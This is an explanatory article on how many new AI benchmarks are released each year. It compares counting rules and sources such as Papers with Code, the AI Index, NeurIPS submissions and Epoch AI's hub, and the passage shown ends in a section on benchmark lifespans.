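# How many new AI benchmarks are introduced each year

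## What counts as a new AI benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Universities, companies and loose groups of volunteers release new ones every year, on anything from reading comprehension to software repair. No complete yearly count appears to exist. Several groups have published partial counts, which differ widely, largely because "one new benchmark" can mean several things.

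The number of new benchmarks matters most to people who forecast AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that most benchmarks stop separating strong systems from stronger ones within years or even months of release, which makes long-run trends hard to study. Progress stays measurable only if new benchmarks replace the old ones, so forecasters want to know how fast the replacements arrive.

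Most attempts to count new benchmarks rely on a few collections. The website Papers with Code gathered benchmark results from research papers through automatic extraction and volunteers. The AI Index is Stanford University's annual report on the state of AI. The research organisation Epoch AI collects results on selected benchmarks.

### The parts of a benchmark

SuperGLUE, a well-known test of English comprehension from 2019, has all the usual parts of a benchmark. One question gives the system a passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and asks whether the drink is a Pepsi product. Another states that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and asks whether the likelier cause is that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put together eight tasks of this kind in *SuperGLUE*, scored each one separately,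 and took the plain average as a system's overall result.

Each task has a dataset, which is its collection of examples. The root beer question comes from BoolQ, whose test portion has 3,245 questions. A dataset is different from a benchmark because several benchmarks can use the same dataset. RTE, for example, is a set of sentence pairs in which the system must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. It grew out of a series of annual competitions and then became part of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Wang and colleagues reused it in SuperGLUE with the same data and format.

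*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark more formally, as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents one or more tasks and that a research community typically chooses as its shared framework for comparing models. The last part of this definition favours tests that people other than their makers use, and many published tests are never used that way.

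SuperGLUE also has a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. The best result on a benchmark up to a given date is the state of the art, or SOTA. In early July 2019, when GLUE was little more than a year old, its SOTA was 88.4, above the 87.1 that Wang and colleagues cite as the human score. They judged that GLUE had too little room left for improvement, so they built SuperGLUE.

Benchmarks in GLUE's condition are usually called saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the leading systems' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically, and they are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when systems beat the human score, because two systems can both do better than people and still differ clearly from each other.

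If the leading scores bunch together well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) use the word for a long period without improvement in the best score, which can happen because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. Stagnation can end, as it did on the PROTEINS benchmark, where the best score stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose sharply. The two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of their noise or ceiling.

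### Releases and stock

The release count is the number of benchmarks that first appear in a given year. The stock is the number in existence, or in some collection, at a given date, whatever their year of release. The two are easy to confuse. For instance, Ott and colleagues analysed a stock of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing that had built up over more than a decade, so using that figure as one year's release count would greatly overstate the number of new benchmarks.

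One also cannot count a year's new benchmarks by subtracting a collection's size last year from its size this year. The collection grows when its maintainers add older tests they had missed, and shrinks when they drop tests that are no longer informative. According to Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI prioritizes benchmarks that systems have not yet saturated, so the size of its hub depends on editorial decisions as well as the supply of new tests.

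### Four choices behind any yearly count

Counting new benchmarks requires deciding what to treat as a single benchmark, which date to use as its release date, which benchmarks to include, and how to handle versions and subsets. Few published counts specify all four.

The unit counted can be a paper, a dataset, a task, or a combination of dataset, task and metric. The 3,765 benchmarks of Ott and colleagues covered 947 distinct tasks, so counting tasks instead of benchmarks cuts the total by about three quarters. The combination is the finest unit. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) reorganised the Papers with Code data so that each result links a model to a dataset, a task and a metric. One example is a model's score on Words in Context, a test of whether a word has the same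 sense in two sentences. Words in Context is one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, but it has its own entry in this scheme.

Counting metrics separately raises the number further, sometimes misleadingly. Blagec and colleagues found that contributors to Papers with Code had written some metrics in more than 60 different ways, so a careless count of combinations would treat spelling variants as separate tests. Ngo and Sakhaee (2022) counted measures of fairness and bias for *Technical AI Ethics*, a chapter of the AI Index. Their total for 2017 was unusually high, partly because seven new metrics came from a single tool for detecting abusive comments, the Perspective API.

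The count also depends on how benchmarks are dated. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark new in the year of its first recorded result, rather than the more obvious year of publication. A test that sat unused for three years would therefore enter their data three years late, and a test with no recorded result would never enter. Publication dates can also be ambiguous. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, appeared online in 2023 and in conference proceedings in 2024. Ho and colleagues list FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with a release date of February 2025, but the paper they cite for it is from 2024. Differences of this size hardly matter for a ten-year trend, but they can move a test from one year's total to the next.

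The admission rule probably affects the count most. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) applied several rules in *Harder Than the Task*. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of about 66,000 papers from six leading conferences between 2023 and 2026, and it classed 6,181 of them as papers whose main contribution was a new benchmark, evaluation dataset or evaluation environment. They found only 166 benchmarks that at least two of five large AI companies had reported for their flagship models. Two public indices, one of them Epoch AI's, listed 106. The most permissive rule therefore gives a count nearly 60 times as large as the strictest, though the comparison isn't exact because the smaller groups also include older tests and tests from outside the six conferences.

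Counting every benchmark released requires a rule for what qualifies as one. *QuitoBench* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, counts a paper if its title contains "benchmark", "-Bench", "new dataset", "introducing" or one of several similar phrases. The reasoning is that people who build a benchmark usually say so in the title. They often do, but this rule would miss *Humanity's Last Exam* and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, because neither title contains any of the phrases.

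Counting only benchmarks that others have used creates a different problem, because it tends to undercount the most recent years, and readers can mistake the low counts for a slowdown. Ngo and Sakhaee included only metrics that at least one other work had cited, and they warned that their figures for 2021 might lag because adoption takes time.

The remaining choice is whether to count versions and subsets of a benchmark separately. The SWE-bench website, for example, lists the original set of 2,294 problems, a Lite subset of 300, a Verified subset of 500, a Multilingual set of 300 and a Multimodal set of 480. It also has a "Bash Only" ranking, in which every model attempts the Verified problems in the same software environment. *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 problems drawn at random from the Verified subset, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation uses the 484 Verified problems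 that work on its infrastructure. These could count as one benchmark, or as seven or eight. Barres and colleagues counted versions and subsets as one benchmark when they went through the companies' reports. Ho and colleagues, working from Epoch AI's hub, list SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark with its own release date.

### Three benchmarks, five totals

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a small batch, such as SuperGLUE (2019), BIG-Bench (2022) and SWE-bench Verified (2024), treated here as if they all came out in the same year.

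SuperGLUE has eight tasks, three of which use two metrics each, so it has eleven combinations of task and metric. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to BIG-Bench, another collection of language-model tests.

Every task in SWE-bench Verified gives the system a software project and a description of a real fault, which it must fix by editing the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of the original problems were close to impossible, for example because a hidden test required an exact warning message that the description never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems, rejected 68.3 percent, and picked the final 500 from the remainder.

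| Counting rule | SuperGLUE | BIG-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each named release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Each research paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Each task | 8 | 204 | 1 | 213 |
| Each pair of task and metric | 11 | at least 204 | 1 | at least 216 |
| Only releases with wholly new data | 0 | at most 1 | 0 | at most 1 |

SWE-bench Verified gets a zero in the second row because OpenAI announced it in a post on its website, not in a research paper.

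In the last row, SuperGLUE fails the test of wholly new data by design. Wang and colleagues required every task to have existing public training data, because they considered newly created datasets risky, and they kept two tasks from GLUE. COPA, the source of the question about the shadow, dates from 2011. SWE-bench Verified fails because all 500 problems come from SWE-bench. BIG-Bench passes only if all 204 contributions used new material, which somebody would have to check task by task.

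This rule seems too strict for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original problems with the best supporting software tested, and 33.2 percent of the Verified ones. Selecting from the original problems changed what the test measured, even though it added no new ones. But OpenAI said the new version superseded the original test set, so it could equally be called a correction. In that case, it adds one to the release count and, if the old version drops out, nothing to the stock of benchmarks.

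Researchers who work with collections of benchmarks have made different compromises about what to count. Ho and colleagues list SuperGLUE and SWE-bench Verified as single benchmarks, but for BIG-Bench they use BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. Akhtar and colleagues left BIG-Bench out of their study because they needed up-to-date leaderboard data for every benchmark.

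The unit of counting changes the apparent trend across years as well as the total. The batch has one benchmark each for 2019, 2022 and 2024 if we count named releases. If we count tasks, it has 8, 204 and 1 for those years, so a single large collaboration would make it look as if benchmark creation surged in 2022 and collapsed in 2024.

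## What did the Papers with Code record show?

In 2022 Papers with Code was by far the largest collection of AI benchmark results. Ott and colleagues used its data to produce the most detailed account of when new benchmarks appeared. They found that new language benchmarks multiplied between 2015 and 2018, many more followed in 2018 and 2019, and fewer appeared in 2020. They described this pattern in words and charts but gave no yearly totals.

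### How the site gathered results

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019, according to Coursera. The site worked partly like a wiki, where anyone could add a task or a result, provided the result was public in a preprint, conference paper or journal. Once people had entered a task or dataset, the site's software searched the preprint server arXiv by keyword for other papers that used it, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Papers with Code also had a tool, AxCell, for extracting tables and results from papers.

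A new benchmark was usually added to Papers with Code only after a person noticed it. Blagec and colleagues put the number of contributors at several thousand, but nobody was responsible for entering every new benchmark.

The automatic links were noisy because the site linked a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name appeared in the paper several times, whether or not the researchers had tested anything on it. Koch and colleagues removed links where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. Some of the most widely used datasets, including the image collections MNIST and ImageNet, had no task labels, so two members of the team labelled the 90 most used ones by hand.

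Koch and colleagues downloaded the site's data on 16 June 2021, when it listed 4,384 datasets and linked 60,647 papers to them. Ott and colleagues used a later copy, from 30 July 2022. Of their 3,765 benchmarks, 1,318 covered 346 language tasks and 2,447 covered 601 vision tasks.

### The yearly pattern

Ott and colleagues dated each benchmark by its first recorded result. By that measure, researchers introduced only a few language benchmarks before 2015. The number of new ones then grew quickly until 2018, especially in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarization. In 2018 and 2019, many new benchmarks appeared for a wide variety of other tasks. Fewer appeared in 2020, and most of those tested inference and reasoning, which Ott and colleagues attributed to models' growing ability in those areas.

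Vision benchmarks appeared earlier, with a first wave for classifying and clustering images around 2013 and others for several more tasks in 2014. Most of the remaining vision tasks got their benchmarks between 2015 and 2019. New image classification benchmarks kept appearing after that, particularly "few-shot" benchmarks, which test whether a system can learn a category from a handful of examples.

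The article does give exact counts of active benchmarks, meaning those with any new result in a given year. These counts peaked in 2020, at 432 for language and 1,100 for vision. But an active benchmark can be of any age, so it is hard to tell from these counts how many were new.

The main chart shows new benchmarks with an icon for each year and task, and larger icons mean more benchmarks. The exact values are in an interactive version online. Ott and colleagues also published supplementary files listing the first result on each benchmark, from which readers could probably build a yearly count.

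The chart leaves out a good part of the data. In a post about how the team made it, Ott explains that they removed every benchmark without at least three results in a single metric, so a benchmark with two results for precision and two for recall was excluded. They also removed tasks that had only one benchmark. The description of rising and falling numbers therefore applies only to benchmarks with at least a little use, in tasks that had more than one benchmark.

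### Why the latest years are unreliable

The three-result rule is more likely to exclude recent benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark dates from 2016 and another from late 2020, and each gets one new result a year. By July 2022, the older one has six or seven results and is on the chart, while the newer one has two and is missing, although researchers use it just as much.

Delays in recording results have a similar effect, because a benchmark enters the data only with its first result. The end of the period is also unclear, since Ott and colleagues give the cutoff as mid-2022 in one place and describe the results as running to mid-2021 in another, possibly a leftover from an earlier draft.

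Ott and colleagues first released the study as a preprint, using Papers with Code data from 16 June 2021, about thirteen months older than the data in the final version. Comparing the two versions shows how much the findings changed with the data.

| | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | 16 June 2021 | 30 July 2022 |
| Language benchmarks | 479 | 1,318 |
| Vision benchmarks | 1,209 | 2,447 |
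| All benchmarks | 1,688 | 3,765 |
| Tasks | 406 | 947 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 66% | 51% |
| Start of rapid growth in language | 2016 | 2015 |
| Year with most abandoned benchmarks | 2020 | 2021 |

The documented reason for the jump from 1,688 to 3,765 is newer data. The extra 2,077 are unlikely to all be benchmarks released in those thirteen months, since the preprint had only 1,688 for the whole period since 2008. Many were almost certainly older tests that contributors entered late. The start of rapid growth in language benchmarks moved from 2016 to 2015, and releases from 2021 and 2022 could not have caused that. The team may also have processed the data differently. Blagec and colleagues, from the same group, counted 3,633 benchmark datasets across all fields of AI in August 2021, so the preprint may have left out some that the site already had.

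The last row of the table shows how a data cutoff can affect the counts. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark "disbanded" from the year in which its results stop. The number of newly disbanded benchmarks peaked in 2020 in the preprint and in 2021 in the final version, in each case the year before the data ended. Both times, Ott and colleagues warned that the cutoff was at least partly responsible. Many of these benchmarks probably had new results after the data ended.

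The drop in new language benchmarks in 2020 is somewhat better supported. It appears in both versions, and by the second, even a benchmark from December 2020 had had about nineteen months to collect three results. There may have been a real slowdown, but its size is less certain, and this data isn't a reliable guide to 2021 or 2022.

### How many benchmarks found users

About half of the 3,765 benchmarks saw very little use. Only 1,935 (51 percent) had results from three or more different dates, and the share was almost the same in language and vision. Ott and colleagues think gaps in the site's data make use look lower than it was, but they still conclude that many benchmarks were never widely adopted.

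Use was concentrated on a few datasets. The top 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 percent, and in vision the top 5 percent appeared in as many as the other 95 percent. Some of this imbalance arose because older datasets had had more time to be used, so Ott and colleagues also looked separately at datasets with first results in 2018. The imbalance among these was smaller but still large. The top 22 percent in language and the top 21 percent in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest.

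They then compared 20 of the most used datasets from 2018 with 20 little-used ones. The popular datasets had a median of 14 papers, compared with 2 for the little-used ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, but none of the little-used ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the little-used ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. With only 40 datasets, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

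Koch and colleagues found the same concentration and showed that it was increasing. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if the papers on a task use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less for language tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use.

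Researchers still kept making new datasets. In the median research area, 62.5 percent of the distinct datasets in use were made for that area's own task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8 percent of usage in papers. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49 percent of papers reported tests on a dataset built for that task. Language research had more datasets made for its own tasks and much less borrowing. The number of benchmarks released could therefore rise while the number in common use falls.

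### How much the site missed

Ott and colleagues did a small audit to check how complete the data were. They picked ten language datasets and ten vision datasets at random from the site. The papers that introduced these datasets and all the papers that cited them totaled 7,595. The team read a random 365 of the citing papers, looking for results that were the best so far on the relevant benchmark.

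They found 14 such papers, or 3.84 percent. At that rate, about 291 of all 7,595 papers would have record results. Papers with Code had record results from 95 papers, roughly a third of that estimate.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a count of only 14 out of 365. A standard 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson's method) for that share runs from about 2.3 to 6.3 percent. This implies between 175 and 481 papers with record results, so the site's coverage could have been anywhere from 20 to 54 percent. The true uncertainty is greater, because a different choice of 20 datasets might have given a different answer.

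It is also somewhat unclear what the 14 papers represent. Ott and colleagues write that they looked for record results that Papers with Code did not already have. If the 14 papers are only those with such results, then all 291 papers are missing from the site and its 95 are additional, so coverage would be about 25 percent. In their own calculation, they treat the 291 as the total, including the 95.

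More important for a yearly count, the audit does not show how many benchmarks the site missed. It measured coverage of record results on 20 benchmarks that were already on the site, so multiplying 3,765 by three would not give the true number of benchmarks. The site may have missed far fewer than two thirds of them, since a single entry is enough to put a benchmark on the list, or it may have missed more, since obscure benchmarks attract few volunteers.

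Ott and colleagues argue that a third is enough for studying broad trends. That is reasonable if the site missed about the same share every year, but Koch and colleagues found evidence that the share changed. They searched the site for 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. It had 58.9 percent of them overall, and its coverage rose from 38.9 percent of the 2015 papers to 68.8 percent of the 2020 papers.

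Suppose researchers had published 100 papers with new benchmarks in 2015 and another 100 in 2020. At those coverage rates, the site would have had 39 of the 2015 papers and 69 of the 2020 papers, so a count would show 77 percent growth when there was none. Rising coverage could explain some of the growth in the late 2010s, but not the drop in 2020, because coverage was at its highest that year.

Koch and colleagues were not very worried about the missing papers, most of which had few citations. The papers on the site accounted for 89.3 percent of all citations to the 46,774 papers, and for at least 86 percent in every year. That is reassuring for a study of influential datasets, but less so for a count of everything released, because a new benchmark that hardly anyone uses is likely to come from the kind of paper that was missing.

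The two checks measured different things, which helps explain why the figure from Ott and colleagues is so much lower. Koch and colleagues checked whether a paper was on the site at all, and they noted that a paper could be there without anyone having entered its datasets or results. The audit by Ott and colleagues also detected those gaps.

### The closure and the revival

Papers with Code shut down on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. The next day, Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it. *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), from Codesota, a website that presents itself as a successor, reports that the old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers and that the leaderboards are gone. Any yearly series built on Papers with Code data therefore has to stop in mid-2025.

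The last year with good coverage may be earlier than that. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has said that the site went unmaintained after Meta acquired it, and someone who said they had managed the project there wrote that the company had let it rot. If volunteers and software were adding fewer results towards the end, the record would be missing new benchmarks from those years, even though the site was still online.

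The data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, in files that Hugging Face dates to the end of July. The archive has about 15,000 dataset entries, 576,000 papers and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. Each row probably groups several benchmarks, because Ott and colleagues had already found 3,765 benchmarks in two fields three years earlier, so the total must be above 2,250.

The dataset entries look more promising for building a longer series. There are more than three times as many as in June 2021, and Koch and colleagues note that the site recorded the date each dataset was introduced. Counting by that date would avoid the delay of waiting for a first result, and the same rule could apply to every year up to 2025. However, this would count datasets rather than benchmarks, with the same uneven coverage and sparse data for the final years.

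In 2026 Rogge launched a new version of Papers with Code, in which AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge checks the results. At launch it covered only high-impact papers that Rogge already knew to have state-of-the-art results, such as those on the Qwen language models, along with some established leaderboards, including one for speech recognition. That makes it useful for finding the best current system on a task. It can't yet be used to continue the yearly count, because the old site accepted any public result that someone entered. If the two datasets were joined, the number of new benchmarks would appear to collapse after 2025 because the new site covers so much less.

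## What do the other counts show, and for which years?

The other published counts reach later years than the Papers with Code data, but none covers all the AI benchmarks released in a year. The number of new fairness and bias measures rose from 7 in 2021 to 19 in 2022. Submissions to a large conference's datasets and benchmarks track grew by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's collection grew from 2 benchmarks to about 40 in its first year, mostly because of what its staff chose to add.

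### Fairness and bias measures, 2016 to 2022

The AI Index has published something close to a yearly release count for measures of fairness and bias. Ngo and Sakhaee report 7 new measures for 2021 in the 2022 edition, and Ngo reports 19 for 2022 in the 2023 edition. The AI Index doesn't appear to have published a similar count for AI as a whole.

The totals mix two kinds of measure. Ngo and Sakhaee use "benchmark" for a fixed set of labelled data, such as StereoSet, which tests whether a language model prefers stereotypes to other descriptions. A "diagnostic metric" measures how a system performs in a particular application, such as whether it makes more mistakes for one group of people than for another. Both editions chart the two kinds separately, and the bars appear to show the following values.

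| Year | Benchmarks | Diagnostic metrics | Sum | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no label |
| 2017 | 0 | 9 | 9 | no label |
| 2018 | 2 | 3 | 5 | no label |
| 2019 | 9 | 13 | 22 | no label |
| 2020 | 4 | 9 | 13 | no label |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2022 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 19 |

The sums don't match the published totals for 2021 and 2022, and there is no obvious explanation. The 2021 sum is too low, but counting some measures as both kinds would make the sums too high in both years. The mismatch is probably larger for 2019. The two kinds add up to 22 that year, but the scale on the 2022 edition's chart of totals only goes up to 15.

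The separate figures are much more uneven than the steady growth both editions describe. The number of new benchmarks reached 9 in 2019, fell to 2 by 2021 and then jumped to 10. The count of new diagnostic metrics is high in 2017 only because seven of the nine came from the Perspective API.

Something similar may have happened in 2022. Ngo writes that some of that year's measures came from large community projects such as BIG-Bench and others were variants of older tests. VLStereoSet, for example, extends StereoSet to systems that generate images. Counting only wholly new tests would give a lower total for 2022 and might make the rise from 2021 smaller.

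The citation lag that Ngo and Sakhaee warned about is a less likely explanation for the rise. Each edition counted its latest year soon after that year ended, so the lag should have lowered both figures to a similar degree.

It is unclear whether the 2021 figure grew after researchers had another year to cite the measures. The separate figures for 2016 to 2021 are the same in both editions, so either very few measures gained their first citation late or Ngo didn't recount the earlier years. The 2023 chart labels only the total for 2022, so the 7 for 2021 may have been revised.

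The biggest weakness of the series is that it covers only fairness, and research on fairness was growing quickly. Ngo reports that FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, accepted more than twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2021. This growth in research could be the main reason new fairness measures nearly tripled, in which case the increase would be weak evidence about new tests of coding or mathematics.

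Still, the series has a clear rule for which benchmarks it includes, which most counts lack. Requiring a citation in at least one other work removes some tests that nobody used, but a work can cite a test without anyone having run it.

### Conference papers, 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. The track received 1,820 submissions in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, an increase of 9.6 percent. The organisers write that submissions had doubled annually through 2024, which would mean about 910 in 2023 and 455 in 2022. These two figures are rough guesses, because the organisers give no exact totals for the earlier years and may be using "doubling" loosely.

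Growth in submissions clearly slowed in 2025, but that doesn't necessarily mean researchers were making new benchmarks at a slower rate. A new track can grow very fast at first by drawing papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That probably explains some of this track's early growth, since NeurIPS created it partly for work that often didn't fit among traditional papers on algorithms.

The organisers also tightened the rules in 2025. Authors had to put their datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The organisers surveyed authors afterwards, and 16 percent of the 851 who replied reported difficulties with hosting. We can't tell from the survey how many people gave up before submitting, or whether the new rules discouraged anyone.

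Submission counts are also a poor measure of releases because they include rejected papers. Authors often revise and resubmit rejected papers, so the same benchmark can appear in two years' totals. Other authors put their benchmark online without submitting it to NeurIPS.

Accepted papers would be a better guide. In 2025, 84 percent of them introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, but the organisers' post does not give the number of accepted papers. If the organisers had accepted a quarter of the submissions, for instance, about 420 accepted papers would have introduced new datasets.

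Even with the real acceptance figure, this wouldn't give a firm minimum for new benchmarks. A paper's new dataset can extend an existing benchmark, and whether that counts as a new benchmark depends on how one treats new versions. The other 16 percent of papers might also include new benchmarks built from old data, as SuperGLUE mostly was.

The count by Barres and colleagues covers more of the field. They counted 6,181 conference papers from 2023 to 2026, an average of about 1,500 a year. This is probably the most useful figure for the scale of recent output, although an average can't show whether the number was rising. There doesn't appear to be a sound yearly count of benchmark papers on the preprint server arXiv. Such a count would also include work that never reached a conference.

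The NeurIPS series is harder to continue after 2025 because NeurIPS widened the track's scope for 2026 and renamed it "Evaluations & Datasets". Researchers can now submit a critique of an existing benchmark, a failed attempt to reproduce a result, or a study of how people interact with a system. Some of this work would previously have gone to the main conference.

The new rules also exclude some papers. A large collection of data is unlikely to qualify if its makers don't explain what problem it addresses and how to evaluate systems that use it. The total could therefore rise or fall even if the number of new benchmarks stayed the same.

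Comparable totals for 2026 don't appear to be public. The NeurIPS call for papers lists a deadline of 6 May 2026, with decisions due by 24 September. To extend the series properly, someone would have to identify the accepted papers that introduce a benchmark, preferably applying the same rule to papers from 2021 to 2025.

The Croissant requirement could eventually make this easier. More than 99 percent of initial submissions in 2025 included a dataset name in the machine-readable description, so a program could list most of the datasets. A person or a language model would still have to decide which were new benchmarks.

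### Epoch AI's collection, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 with two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of high-school competition problems. Epoch AI chose them because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and frequently used.

Epoch AI later added harder tests and results from other organisations' leaderboards to its hub. Among benchmarks that others run, it prioritises those that resemble economically valuable work and would be too expensive for Epoch AI to run. By September 2026, it described the hub as covering more than 40 evaluations.

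The hub supplies data for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. In June 2026 the index combined 41 distinct benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Combining them is useful because a single benchmark can't show which of two models is stronger if both score close to zero or both score close to 100 percent.

The index gets around this by using models that have taken more than one test. Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how the two models compare, and their other scores then help show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

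The calculation assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, at the same difficulty of 145.4. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the rest of the scale.

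Epoch AI changed the method in November 2026. Previously, it chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The new Bayesian version estimates a range of plausible values for each. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) give better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

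The new method can't handle scores of exactly 100 percent, so it lowers them to 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Either way, a change of method can change the models' scores even when no one releases a new benchmark.

The number of benchmarks in the collection can also change without any new releases. It rose from 2 in November 2024 to about 40 in November 2025, when Epoch AI described how the index worked, and was 41 in June 2026. If we treated this growth as a release count, researchers would have produced about 38 benchmarks in the first year and about one in the next seven months, which the conference figures alone rule out.

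Some of the growth came from tests that were already several years old. Epoch AI added older benchmarks to the index because tests at many levels of difficulty make its estimates more precise. The hub includes MMLU, for example, which dates from 2020.

The collection's contents also depend on its purpose. The general index has almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI made a cybersecurity version with 34 additional benchmarks, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Adding those to the 41 in the general index would bring the total to 75, again without any new releases. The general index also leaves out tests that rank models with chess-style Elo ratings, because it requires scores between 0 and 1, so even a very popular new test of that kind could be left out.

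This selectiveness suits Epoch AI's main aim of tracking the best AI systems, because a few dozen informative tests are more useful for that than thousands that nobody runs. Sorting its benchmarks by original release date would avoid the problem of older tests being added late, but about 40 benchmarks spread over several years would leave only a handful for each year. Epoch AI's preference for unsaturated tests would also skew the counts towards recent years.

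Epoch AI has also started to assess the quality of benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the launch of these Benchmark Reviews in October 2026. If the reviews cover enough benchmarks, they could be used to count the new ones that have been checked for flaws, which for many purposes would be more useful than counting every release.

### Benchmarks in developers' documents, 2022 to 2025

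Akhtar and colleagues counted the benchmarks that AI developers use to report their models' performance. They found 190 different benchmarks in 61 developer documents from 2022 to 2025. This count measures adoption, because developers had chosen to run or report these tests.

The 190 tests may include some released before those four years, because a developer in 2025 can report a result on a test from 2019. The count also includes each test only once, however many documents mention it. Dividing 190 by four would therefore give a meaningless yearly average. A release count would require sorting the 190 by original release date, and even then the latest years would look low because adoption takes time.

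Developers may also prefer benchmarks on which their models do well, or repeat the ones competitors used so that customers can compare scores. They might never use a good test of a little-used language or a narrow scientific problem.

The count of 190 is close to the 166 benchmarks that Barres and colleagues found in company reports, and both are far below the 6,181 conference papers. The periods and counting rules differ too much to calculate an adoption rate, but it seems clear that most new benchmarks never become standard tests for the leading models.

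### The counts side by side

| Source | Unit | Years | Figures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index (Ngo and Sakhaee; Ngo) | New fairness and bias measures with at least one citation in another work | 2016–2022 | 7 in 2021; 19 in 2022 | Covers one fast-growing topic; recent measures may lack citations |
| NeurIPS | Submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track | 2021–2025 | 1,820 in 2024; 1,995 in 2025 | Includes rejected and resubmitted papers; depends on the track's popularity and rules |
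| Barres and colleagues | Papers mainly about a new benchmark, dataset or environment | 2023–2026 | 6,181 in total, or about 1,500 a year | Covers six conferences; relies on automatic classification |
| Epoch AI | Stock of selected benchmarks | 2024–2026 | 2 in November 2024; about 40 in November 2025; 41 in June 2026 | Depends on editorial choices; includes older tests |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Benchmarks of any age in 61 developer documents | 2022–2025 | 190 in total | Includes only tests that developers chose to report |

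## Do benchmarks wear out faster, and does that bring in new ones?

Several well-known AI benchmarks have gone from very hard to nearly solved in about two years. It is less clear whether benchmarks in general wear out faster than they used to, because nobody seems to have properly compared how long older and newer ones stay useful. Saturation prompts researchers to build some new benchmarks, but they would probably be building more of them anyway.

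### Claims about lifespans

Epoch AI states that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states in its chapter highlights that tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months", but later in the same chapter it states that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years.

Estimates also differ within Epoch AI. In its May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho put the lifespan at months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, gave GPQA as an example of a durable test. It was finished in late 2023, and Burnham thinks it saturated about two years later.

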